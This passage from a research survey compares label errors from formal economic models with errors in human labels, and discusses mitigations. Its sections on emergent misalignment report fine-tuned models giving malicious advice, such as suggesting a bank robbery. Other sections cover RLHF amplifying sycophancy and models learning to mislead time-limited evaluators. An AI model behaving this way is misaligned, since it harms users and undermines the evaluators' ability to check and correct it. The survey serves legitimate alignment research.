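
In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards make J zero, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic improvement.

The gains were mostly confined to one family of models and to older tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and on a newer mathematics competition the gains largely vanished. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

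- The training method limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. This "clipping" may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in a code-like style.
- The model may have memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could complete the rest in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised material.
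- Stronger models may benefit whatever family they belong to. Researchers who favour this explanation found gains in other families and argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the result depends on how far pre-training has progressed. Random rewards did almost nothing for early versions of a model, but some runs that started from versions from the middle of training reached high accuracy. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the model must already have had the ability.

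Random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math by strengthening a style that already correlated with right answers. That would be consistent with the finding that approving "python" destroyed accuracy, because the favoured style in the arithmetic task correlated with wrong answers. Because random rewards can improve a model, improvement after training is poor evidence that the labels were right. A study of computed labels therefore needs a comparison model trained on random labels.

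### From narrow errors to broad misbehaviour

The errors described so far affected how well a model did the task it was trained on, but errors can also change its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

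*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training on the wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

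The researchers looked for the cause of the misalignment in the model's internal activations and found features that correspond to different types of character. The most important was active on text by morally questionable people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then appears in other situations.

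How much wrong data this takes depends on what else is in the training set and how researchers test the model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. They also wrote recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. They tested the models with standard questions and with versions of them that resembled the training data. The table shows their GPT-4o results alongside OpenAI's.

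| Wrong data | Rest of the training set | Standard questions | More sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Secure code | Mild misalignment at 75% wrong | Malicious-character feature more active at 5% |
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Correct health advice | Misalignment at 25% wrong | Malicious-character feature more active at 5% |
| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Helpful conversation | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned, even at 90% wrong | 22% of answers misaligned at 20% wrong, when asked to reply in a code format |
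| Poisonous fish recipes (Dubiński and colleagues) | Safe recipes | No misaligned answers at 10% to 30% wrong | At 20% wrong, 1% to 9% misaligned on three questions about the sea |

There is therefore no single proportion of errors that is always safe. Of these experiments, the one with recipes is the closest to using a formal model that omits a variable, because the errors depended entirely on one feature of the case. The trained model learned to misbehave whenever that feature was present, even outside recipes. Tests that didn't mention fish or the sea would have missed the problem.

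*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested five mixtures of correct and incorrect data in each of four subjects. Its graphs show a clear effect on moral behaviour in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and no clear effect in code. But the paper contradicts itself on whether 10% to 25% wrong data does serious damage, so it is weak evidence about the effects of small proportions.

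Later studies found large differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions on the subject used for training. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for one Mistral model. The Qwen model may have changed so little partly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on wrong advice about careers, cars or education made more than 40% of an OLMo model's answers misaligned, most often on questions close to the training data.

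Some of the findings may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. The misalignment itself still appeared, so the effect should not be dismissed, but comparisons need to be designed carefully.

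### Bad advice and wrong calculations

A misspecified solver gives consistent, well-reasoned answers to a slightly different problem. It is unclear whether the effects of training on these answers would spread in the same way as the effects of training on openly harmful advice.

Several findings suggest that it could. Plausible errors were no safer than absurd ones in the OpenAI experiments. The effect also appeared when researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, so it doesn't depend on a model copying text from a malicious writer. Consistency also seems to matter. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, how 32 datasets would affect 17 models. They had an AI agent rate how coherently each dataset pushed towards particular kinds of misbehaviour, rather than containing scattered noise.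 A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that emerged. A solver's labels are extremely coherent, but they may push towards something quite different, such as caution or hard bargaining.

Mathematics is the most useful subject for this comparison, because a wrong sum isn't harmful in itself. The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment from wrong mathematics as from other wrong advice. In Domingues and colleagues' study, training on wrong mathematics produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions that most researchers use, but deception rose by 0.31 on the scale described above. That increase would take a model that was already deceptive in 60% of test cases to about 72%. Their deception test compares a model's answers with reference answers, so a model that had become less competent could look more deceptive. They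 measured competence separately and think a loss of competence doesn't explain the shifts, but they can't rule that out. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

Other findings suggest that a solver's errors would spread less, or differently. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination, which have little in common with a page of expected-value arithmetic. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1 when the test questions resembled the training prompts, so an innocent reason for the answers reduced the effect without removing it. Lu and colleagues' GPT-4o did better on safety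 tests after training on 400 solved prisoner's dilemmas, but that is a small training set, and the tests didn't measure emergent misalignment.

If training strengthens whatever character makes the labels more likely, its effect depends on what kind of character would give a solver's answers. In the earlier example, an offer's value depends on money and trust, but the formal model counts only money. If the training text describes a damaged relationship and the label ignores it, the label's most likely author is a greedy or careless negotiator. The student might then become greedy or careless elsewhere, and questions written to detect malice could miss the change. If the text never mentions the relationship, the label is a good answer to the question and is no evidence of bad character in its author.

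This is speculation, but the Kimi K2.6 experiment gives it some support, because the assumption built into the score spread from how the model played to the views it stated.

### A direct test

To settle the question, an experiment would train copies of one model on identical items, changing one of the solver's assumptions between copies. Existing studies come close to this design. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on two utility functions, but changed the agent's objective rather than a factual assumption. Qiu and colleagues trained on a Bayesian teacher with a wrong prior, but reported only how accurately the students chose. Wang, Li and Chen wrote a program that labels gambles and lets a developer change its parameters from the command line, so it provides most of what such a test needs.

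The money-and-trust example would work well. Each item would describe two offers and state that the client counts a unit of trust as worth two units of money, so the right answer is a matter of fact. Three solvers would then label the same items:

| Offers (money, trust) | Counts both | Counts only money | Counts only trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) v. (1, 0) | First | First | First |
| (3, −1.8) v. (1, −0.6) | Second | First (wrong) | Second |
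| (3, 0) v. (1, 0.5) | First | First | Second (wrong) |

The two wrong solvers make opposite mistakes, which would help identify what the students learned. If the money-only student neglected relationships in new situations and the trust-only student neglected costs, each would have learned to apply its solver's assumption beyond the training task. If both became more deceptive or hostile, the cause would more likely be training on wrong answers in general. If neither differed from the student trained on correct labels in new situations, the wrong labels would have affected only the training task.

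The researchers could set the share of wrong labels at, say, 5%, 25% and 75% by choosing how many items the solvers disagree on. At 5% and 25%, a fourth student would get the same number of wrong labels scattered at random, to separate the effect of errors that follow a rule from the effect of errors in general. The worked answers would have to match in length and tone. Because models differ so much, the researchers would also need several training runs per condition and more than one base model.

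The tests should start with new offers in the training format, to confirm that each student learned its solver's rule. They should then move to questions without computed labels, such as whether a manager should break a promise to staff to save money, or whether a charity should spend most of its budget on keeping one donor happy. Broader questions about honesty and harm should come in two versions, one plain and one in the training format, because a student might misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training data.

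A second round would remove every mention of trust from the training text but keep the money-only labels, so nothing in the text would show that the labels ignored anything. If the new student neglected relationships as much as the one trained on text that mentioned trust, the visible disregard for trust couldn't be the main cause. If the effect disappeared, a formal model that ignores facts in the prompt would be more of a concern for developers than one that omits a variable the prompt never mentions.

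## How errors in human labels compare

When a formal model counts only money, its labels don't reflect a damaged relationship, even if the prompt describes one. A person labelling the same cases would probably take the relationship into account without being told to. But human labels can be biased as well as noisy, because many human errors follow a pattern. Developers also usually pass human labels through a formal model before training on them, so human and computed labels are not fully separate.

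### How often raters disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters choosing at random would agree with each other 50% of the time. The raters who supplied the training data agreed about 73% of the time, and a separate group agreed about 77% of the time.

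If every comparison had one right answer and raters erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). But the agreement rate does not measure errors that raters share. Two people who both favour the longer answer will agree even when it is worse.

How often human raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), people grading students' mathematics with a shared rubric gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two marks or more. On questions of value, some disagreement isn't error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that raters can hold different but equally valid views, and that pooling their choices into a single score hides this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed about AI answers because they followed different clinical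 philosophies, and averaging their scores doesn't settle which philosophy is right.

Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In a dataset of chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, a person's ratings of two requests that meant the same thing differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One rater gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

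This inconsistency appears to be systematic. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. The scale may explain part of this link, because someone who scores nearly every request above 90 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

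### Fatigue and haste

People can tire during long labelling projects. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students sorted about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, into five categories such as positive, negative and neutral. Their agreement score, which corrects for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five categories, these scores mean that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

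Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped reading closely. Haste doesn't seem to have caused the drop in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

Timing predicted agreement much better. The agreement score was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines spread the later work over more days. But students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together, so some of the near-perfect agreement could come from discussing the labels.

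Labels given on autopilot are close to random errors, because they depend on the previous label and hardly at all on the tweet. Errors would do more harm if working conditions pushed all raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful or distressing work might do this, for example by making raters favour emotionally warm answers, but it does not measure the effect. Such a shared bias would matter because n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are as informative as about nine independent ones.

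### Long, flattering and convincing answers

The best-documented tendency that raters share is a preference for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters choose longer answers disproportionately often, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew in the data. But length isn't always a flaw. When researchers weakened the link between length and reward, the reward models became less accurate overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

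Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues showed this in 2023 by analysing existing preference data, and found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than other answers. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and increased sycophancy in every setup they tested.

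RLHF can greatly amplify a small bias in human labels. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer to the honest one, and a model starts out giving each half the time. A model trained to copy the raters' choices would give the agreeable answer 55% of the time. In RLHF, the usual method of converting choices into scores puts the agreeable answer ahead by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With a penalty λ for departing from the original model, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play, the best policy has odds of e^(0.2/λ) in favour of the agreeable answer. The model then gives that answer 88% of the time if λ is 0.1, and 98% if λ is 0.05.

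Raters don't cause all of these errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people and found that the models often overrate features people care less about. The mismatch was over 50% for vague or jargon-filled answers, but only about 15% for clearly structured ones.

People can also approve a wrong answer because it is convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators took dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that after a model was trained with RLHF, evaluators working under time limits approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about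 long texts and 18 points on programming problems. A solver's labels don't depend on how well an answer is written, but an agent can still exploit whatever the solver's formula overrates.

### A model that learned people's mistakes

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) directly test whether human errors are predictable, which they would not be if they were random. In their task, a made-up word such as "wudsy" applies to some coloured shapes, and the learner has to work out the rule from examples. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both". They fine-tuned one copy of the language model Gemma on the correct labels, which are calculated from the rule, and another on the proportion of people who had called each shape "wudsy".

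On new lists of shapes, the copy trained on correct labels was right 92.7% of the time by the last quarter of a list, compared with 83.5% for people, but it explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. The copy trained on people's answers was less accurate but explained 84.8% of that variation. It predicted people's answers about as well on 20 rules left out of training, although those rules shared parts with the training rules.

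A learner can therefore pick up human mistakes as a pattern, just as it can pick up a solver's. But some of the gap between the two copies may come from the label format. The correct labels were always yes or no, while the human data were proportions, so only the copy trained on the human data practiced giving in-between answers.

### The formal model behind human preferences

A list of choices isn't yet a reward. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a utility u and a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

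e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b)))

If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the model assigns A a utility that is higher by ln(73/27), or about 1. It treats disagreement as noise around one set of utilities that all raters share. It also makes predictions that may not hold for real raters. For example, if they prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by nine to one.

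The assumption fails when raters' choices depend on something the reward model can't see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, which can be the rater's identity, their mood, or how they understood the instructions. It is an omitted variable that affects the labels even if every rater reports their preference perfectly.

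They prove that if developers fit the Bradley–Terry model anyway, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the learned utilities rank the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. In a version with three possible answers, 60% of raters come from richer families and rank essay tips first, grants second and campus jobs third. The other 40% come from poorer families and rank grants first, campus jobs second and essay tips third.

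| Answer | Preferred to essay tips | Preferred to grants | Preferred to campus jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Grants | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Campus jobs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks grants first, although most raters prefer essay tips to either alternative. If the developer had left campus jobs out of the comparisons, essay tips would have won 60% to 40%. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on whether the data includes a third that nobody ranks first.

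Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the richer group falsely ranks campus jobs above grants, the average for grants drops to 40% and essay tips win with 60%. Computing labels with a solver removes the raters' motive to misreport, but the people who supply the solver's numbers might have one.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose essay tips are worth one point more than grant information to 80% of students, and ten points less to the other 20%, who are poorer. Grant information is better by 1.2 points on average, but the learned utility is higher for essay tips by ln(80/20), about 1.4. That figure would be the same if the difference for the poorer students were a thousand points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ordinary method still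 ranks answers correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

A formal model that maximises average utility does account for how strongly people hold their preferences. But somebody has to decide how much utility a grant gives a stranger, and economists have long disputed whether comparing utility between people makes sense. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

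Hidden context also affects real training data. One widely used dataset combines comparisons from raters who judged helpfulness with comparisons from raters who judged harmlessness. The raters may all have followed their instructions perfectly, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts. A model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

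### Inferring goals from behaviour

Developers can also infer what people want from their actions instead of from ratings, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a behavioural model, a formula for how goals lead to actions. The usual formulas assume either that people always take the best action, or that they sometimes make mistakes but take better actions more often.

Suppose a woman values the health benefits of a gym visit at 10 points and the effort at 6. By her own values she should go, but when she decides, she gives future benefits only half their weight, so the visit looks like a loss of one point. If she also makes random errors following the Bradley–Terry formula, she goes 27% of the time. An algorithm that accounts for the random errors but not her impatience infers that the benefit is 5 points, half the true figure, and an assistant trained on that estimate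 would help her cancel her membership.

Other mistakes in the behavioural model are less serious. If the algorithm overestimates how random her choices are, it multiplies every inferred difference between the options by the same factor, so her ranking of them stays the same. Skalse and Abate study which errors are harmless in this way. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they say it is well known that the standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications, and set out the conditions under which each can still be used. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they examine how far the inferred goals can be from the true ones, and say it is unrealistic to expect a behavioural model with no misspecification because human behaviour is too complex.

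A solver inherits the same mistakes if a developer calibrates its utility function on people's choices.

### How well economic theories predict people

A formal model may still describe people well enough to be useful. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) scores a model's completeness on a scale from 0%, for a naive guess, to 100%, for the best possible prediction from the same information. One of its datasets contains 8,906 valuations of gambles by Swiss students. The naive guess, that people value a gamble at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. The best possible prediction still had an error of 65.58, because people differ in how they value the same gamble. Cumulative prospect theory, which lets people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38. Its completeness is therefore (103.81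 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58), or 95%.

| What people did | Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Valued gambles | Expected utility | 11% |
| Valued gambles | Cumulative prospect theory | 95% |
| Chose a move in an unfamiliar game | Cognitive hierarchy | 67–68% in two sets of games, 97% in a third |
| Tried to write random coin flips | The better of two theories | 24% |

The cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players choose at random, some respond to random players, and others respond to players less sophisticated than themselves. It did best in games where one move was much better than the rest against a random opponent. Completeness therefore depends on which cases the experimenters chose, and prospect theory's completeness of 95% might not hold for gambles with more than two outcomes.

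Fudenberg and colleagues also fitted each theory's parameters to the same kind of data they tested it on, so a developer who takes parameters from published work should expect lower completeness. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested this on gambles from the same experiment. With parameters drawn from the range found in earlier research, expected utility kept 85% of its fitted completeness, prospect theory kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%.

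A theory that predicts people's choices well can still be a bad source of labels. Prospect theory predicts well partly because it reproduces how people misjudge probabilities, so an agent trained on the choices it predicts would learn to misjudge them too. Expected utility theory describes these students' choices poorly, but some of them might prefer an adviser that follows it.

Researchers can also train a predictive model directly on human data. In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of the language model Llama fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in nearly all of the experiments. This suggests that human choices contain regularities the specialised theories miss. But a developer can't read Centaur's assumptions directly, as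 they can with a utility function.

### What people do and what they approve of

Centaur was trained on people's choices, but RLHF trains models on people's approval, and people may approve of behaviour that they don't show themselves, such as staying calm after a partner cheats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 language models with versions of them that had gone through alignment training, which usually includes learning from preferences. The table shows how often each version was better at predicting what people did.

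| Human decisions | Original model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, bargaining and persuasion | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

The original models did better when people had a history with their opponent and could retaliate or build a reputation. Even in bargaining, the aligned models won more of the first-round comparisons, 61 to 32, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onward.

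In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. Training on human approval may therefore push a model towards textbook play, as training on a solver does, and away from the reciprocity people show in long relationships. If so, human ratings would be a poor check on a solver that treats every interaction as a one-shot game.

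This evidence is indirect. Companies' alignment training mixes human preferences with other data, so the experiment can't show that raters caused the shift. It also measured how the models predict people, which may differ from how the models themselves act.

### The two sources side by side

Errors in computed labels are usually easier to correct than errors in human labels. If a developer learns that 40% of second movers return cooperation, not the 28% the model assumed, they can change one number and recompute every label. Correcting raters' taste for long answers means writing new instructions, collecting new comparisons and checking that the raters followed the instructions. But somebody has to find the error first. A formal model's documentation lists the model's assumptions but can't list what its author never thought of, so finding the error may depend on a person looking at a label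 and objecting to it.

The best argument for human labels is that people can notice problems their instructions don't mention, but this ability is also among the least tested. The studies above measure how often raters disagree, drift or are swayed by a confident style, but not how often they spot a broken promise or a harmed third party that the instructions left out.

In the table, "measured" means data support the entry, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the labels are made or from general reasoning.

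| | Labels from a formal model | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of error | Errors follow from false or missing assumptions (argued) | Random slips mixed with shared tendencies, such as favouring long or agreeable answers (measured) |
| Visibility of assumptions | Anyone can inspect the stated assumptions, but not the omissions (argued) | Raters' circumstances and their reading of the task mostly go unrecorded (argued) |
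| Consistency | The same solver gives the same label for the same inputs, apart from ties and deliberate randomness (argued) | Harm ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases (measured) |
| Coverage of unstated considerations | None, unless a listed variable happens to track them (argued) | Raters can notice them, but nobody knows how often they do (argued) |
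| Cost of correction | Low once someone has found the error (argued) | Higher, because it usually takes new instructions and new labels (argued) |
| Correlation across examples | One fixed belief changed three of six prisoner's dilemma labels, all in the same direction (measured) | Raters share some preferences (measured), and working conditions may shift many raters at once (argued) |

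## Ways to detect and reduce inherited modelling errors

Some methods look for mistakes in computed labels before training, and others limit what the student learns from the mistakes that remain. Researchers developed most of them for robots, reward models or deliberately bad training data, so the results are indirect evidence of how well the methods would work on labels from economic models.

### Recomputing the labels

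The simplest check is to vary an assumption, re-solve the formal model and see which labels change. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) does something similar with an economic model that calculates the best subsidy for an agent running experiments. Shifting the costs, the benefit of approval and the beliefs by 5%, one group at a time, hardly changes the subsidy or the social benefit.

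Changing one assumption at a time can miss errors, as the prisoner's dilemmas from earlier show. In the game with payoffs of 90 / 75 / 30 / 10, the training beliefs gave the wrong label, but correcting either belief alone doesn't reveal it:

| Return cooperation | Cooperate after a defection | Cooperate first | Defect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (assumed) | 11% (assumed) | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| 40% (observed) | 11% (assumed) | 36.0 | 36.6 |
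| 28% (assumed) | 1% (observed) | 28.2 | 30.6 |
| 40% (observed) | 1% (observed) | 36.0 | 30.6 |

The result of the check also depends on the size of the change. Suppose a developer varies the 28% by five points in each direction and leaves the 11% alone. Two of the six labels flip, one wrong and one right, and the check misses the other two wrong labels. If the developer instead uses the full range seen across the six games, 15% to 50%, all six labels flip, and discarding them leaves no training data.

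It helps to measure how much harm a wrong label would do, as well as whether a modelling error changes the label. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) solves its model with wrong inputs, then scores the resulting policy in the correct model. The policy still performed well under moderate errors. But even small errors can do harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) constructs a case where the assumed model of a person is wrong about only a tiny range of actions. The one observed action falls in that range, and the inferred goal is nearly the opposite of the true one.

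A developer can drop a doubtful label or give it less weight in training, but turning it into a mixed target is usually a bad idea. For the printed training item, if the share who return cooperation is equally likely to be anywhere from 15% to 50%, cooperating first is best in 84% of that range. A student trained on an 84–16 mixture would defect 16% of the time, even though cooperating is better on average.

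*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gave suspect preference labels less weight in training, which worked well against random errors. With 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its language model won 53% to 55% of comparisons against one trained by the ordinary method on clean labels. The method identifies suspect labels by how strongly the model favours each answer. It might miss a solver's errors, because a model trained on the solver's labels can learn those errors as a pattern.

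Requiring several teachers to agree also misses errors that they all share. *CriticGen* (2026) keeps a training score only when multiple teacher models agree on it, which removes errors that only some teachers make. But if every solver counts only money, their scores will all leave out trust.

### Choosing the contested cases

Lu and colleagues favoured games where different types of player would act differently. This is roughly the opposite of a sensitivity check, because it concentrates training on labels that depend on the choice of model.

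Cases where models disagree are more useful as questions for people, since a human answer can show which model is wrong. But asking only about those cases can introduce errors of its own. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, a modeller who trusted the line would expect to learn most from observations at the two ends. The line through those two points is y = x, and its average squared error over the whole range is 1/30, six times that of the best line, y = x − 1/6.

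*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits this kind of error into three parts. In this example, the best line's error contributes 1/180 and the unrepresentative data contribute 1/36. The third part, an interaction between the two, is zero here but can raise or lower the total in nonlinear models. The paper's selection rule favours cases that are representative as well as informative, and in its experiments this worked better than choosing for information alone.

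Choosing cases by disagreement may not even be more efficient. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which selecting comparisons where several reward models were uncertain did no better than random selection. A developer could therefore send people both the cases with disagreement and a random sample of the rest. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement in medicine. Clinicians can label the difficult cases, provided that random audits also cover the AI-labelled ones and the developer records where each label came from.

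### Varying the model's assumptions

Roboticists often train a robot in many simulated worlds with different friction, weights and delays, a method called domain randomization. A developer could similarly vary a solver's assumptions by drawing a new rate of returned cooperation for each training item and stating it in the text. The student would then have to use the stated rate. Lu and colleagues' agent, which saw a rate of 28% every time, seems to have memorised it.

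If the rate of returned cooperation varies across items but the items don't state it, the same situation gets different labels, and the student will tend to learn the most common one. Varying the rate then protects against one extreme belief about it, but not against a range centred on the wrong value. It also can't make up for an omitted variable, such as the chance that two firms will meet again, because no rate of returned cooperation represents that chance.

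Some robustness can carry over to problems absent from training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools under varied faults. The training included no runtime errors, yet it closed about 27% of the performance gap they caused. The paper attributes this to more persistent retrying, which wouldn't help an agent that had learned to ignore trust.

Training a policy to work across too wide a range of conditions may make it cautious even in normal ones, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in following its target forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training with a narrow range of conditions, 0.20 with a medium range and 0.27 with a wide one.

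### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious approach is to choose the action with the best worst-case result. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, connect this to the sensitivity check. If a decision-maker prefers one action to another only when it does better under every plausible model, the ranking is safe but leaves many pairs of actions unranked. Comparing worst-case results is a cautious way to rank those pairs.

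A worst-case label depends on which assumptions the developer thought to vary. In the printed prisoner's dilemma, if the share of people who return cooperation could be anywhere from 15% to 50%, cooperating first is worth at least 41.05 points. Defecting is worth 43.72, so the worst-case label is "defect". But if the share who cooperate after a defection is also uncertain, from 1% to 13%, defecting could be worth as little as 38.52, and the label changes to "cooperate".

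The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a version that also allows for models nobody has listed. It imagines an adversary who can replace the assumed probabilities q with any others, p, but pays a penalty for moving away from them:

value = minimum over p of [average utility under p + λ × KL(p, q)]

KL is the divergence used earlier, and a smaller λ means more fear that the model is wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend the rule to several reference models by also taking the worst of those. With one reference model, the minimum works out as

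−λ × ln(average of e^(−u/λ) under q)

If utility equals the number of dollars and λ is 100, this is the CARA calculation with α = 0.01. An agent that guards only against a wrong model can therefore be exactly as cautious as one that dislikes risk.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much the developer knows. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that worst-case control did better than averaging over models when data were scarce, because it could stabilise a system that was only roughly known. With more data, averaging reached the best possible rate of improvement. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) reports results from a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. A pessimistic planner generally did worst,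 and adding more possible worlds made it worse still, while the optimistic planner did best or nearly best.

Developers can apply the same idea to reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares using the average score of several reward models with using the lowest. Using the lowest score protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that some errors are common to every model in an ensemble.

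### Starting from theory and correcting with human data

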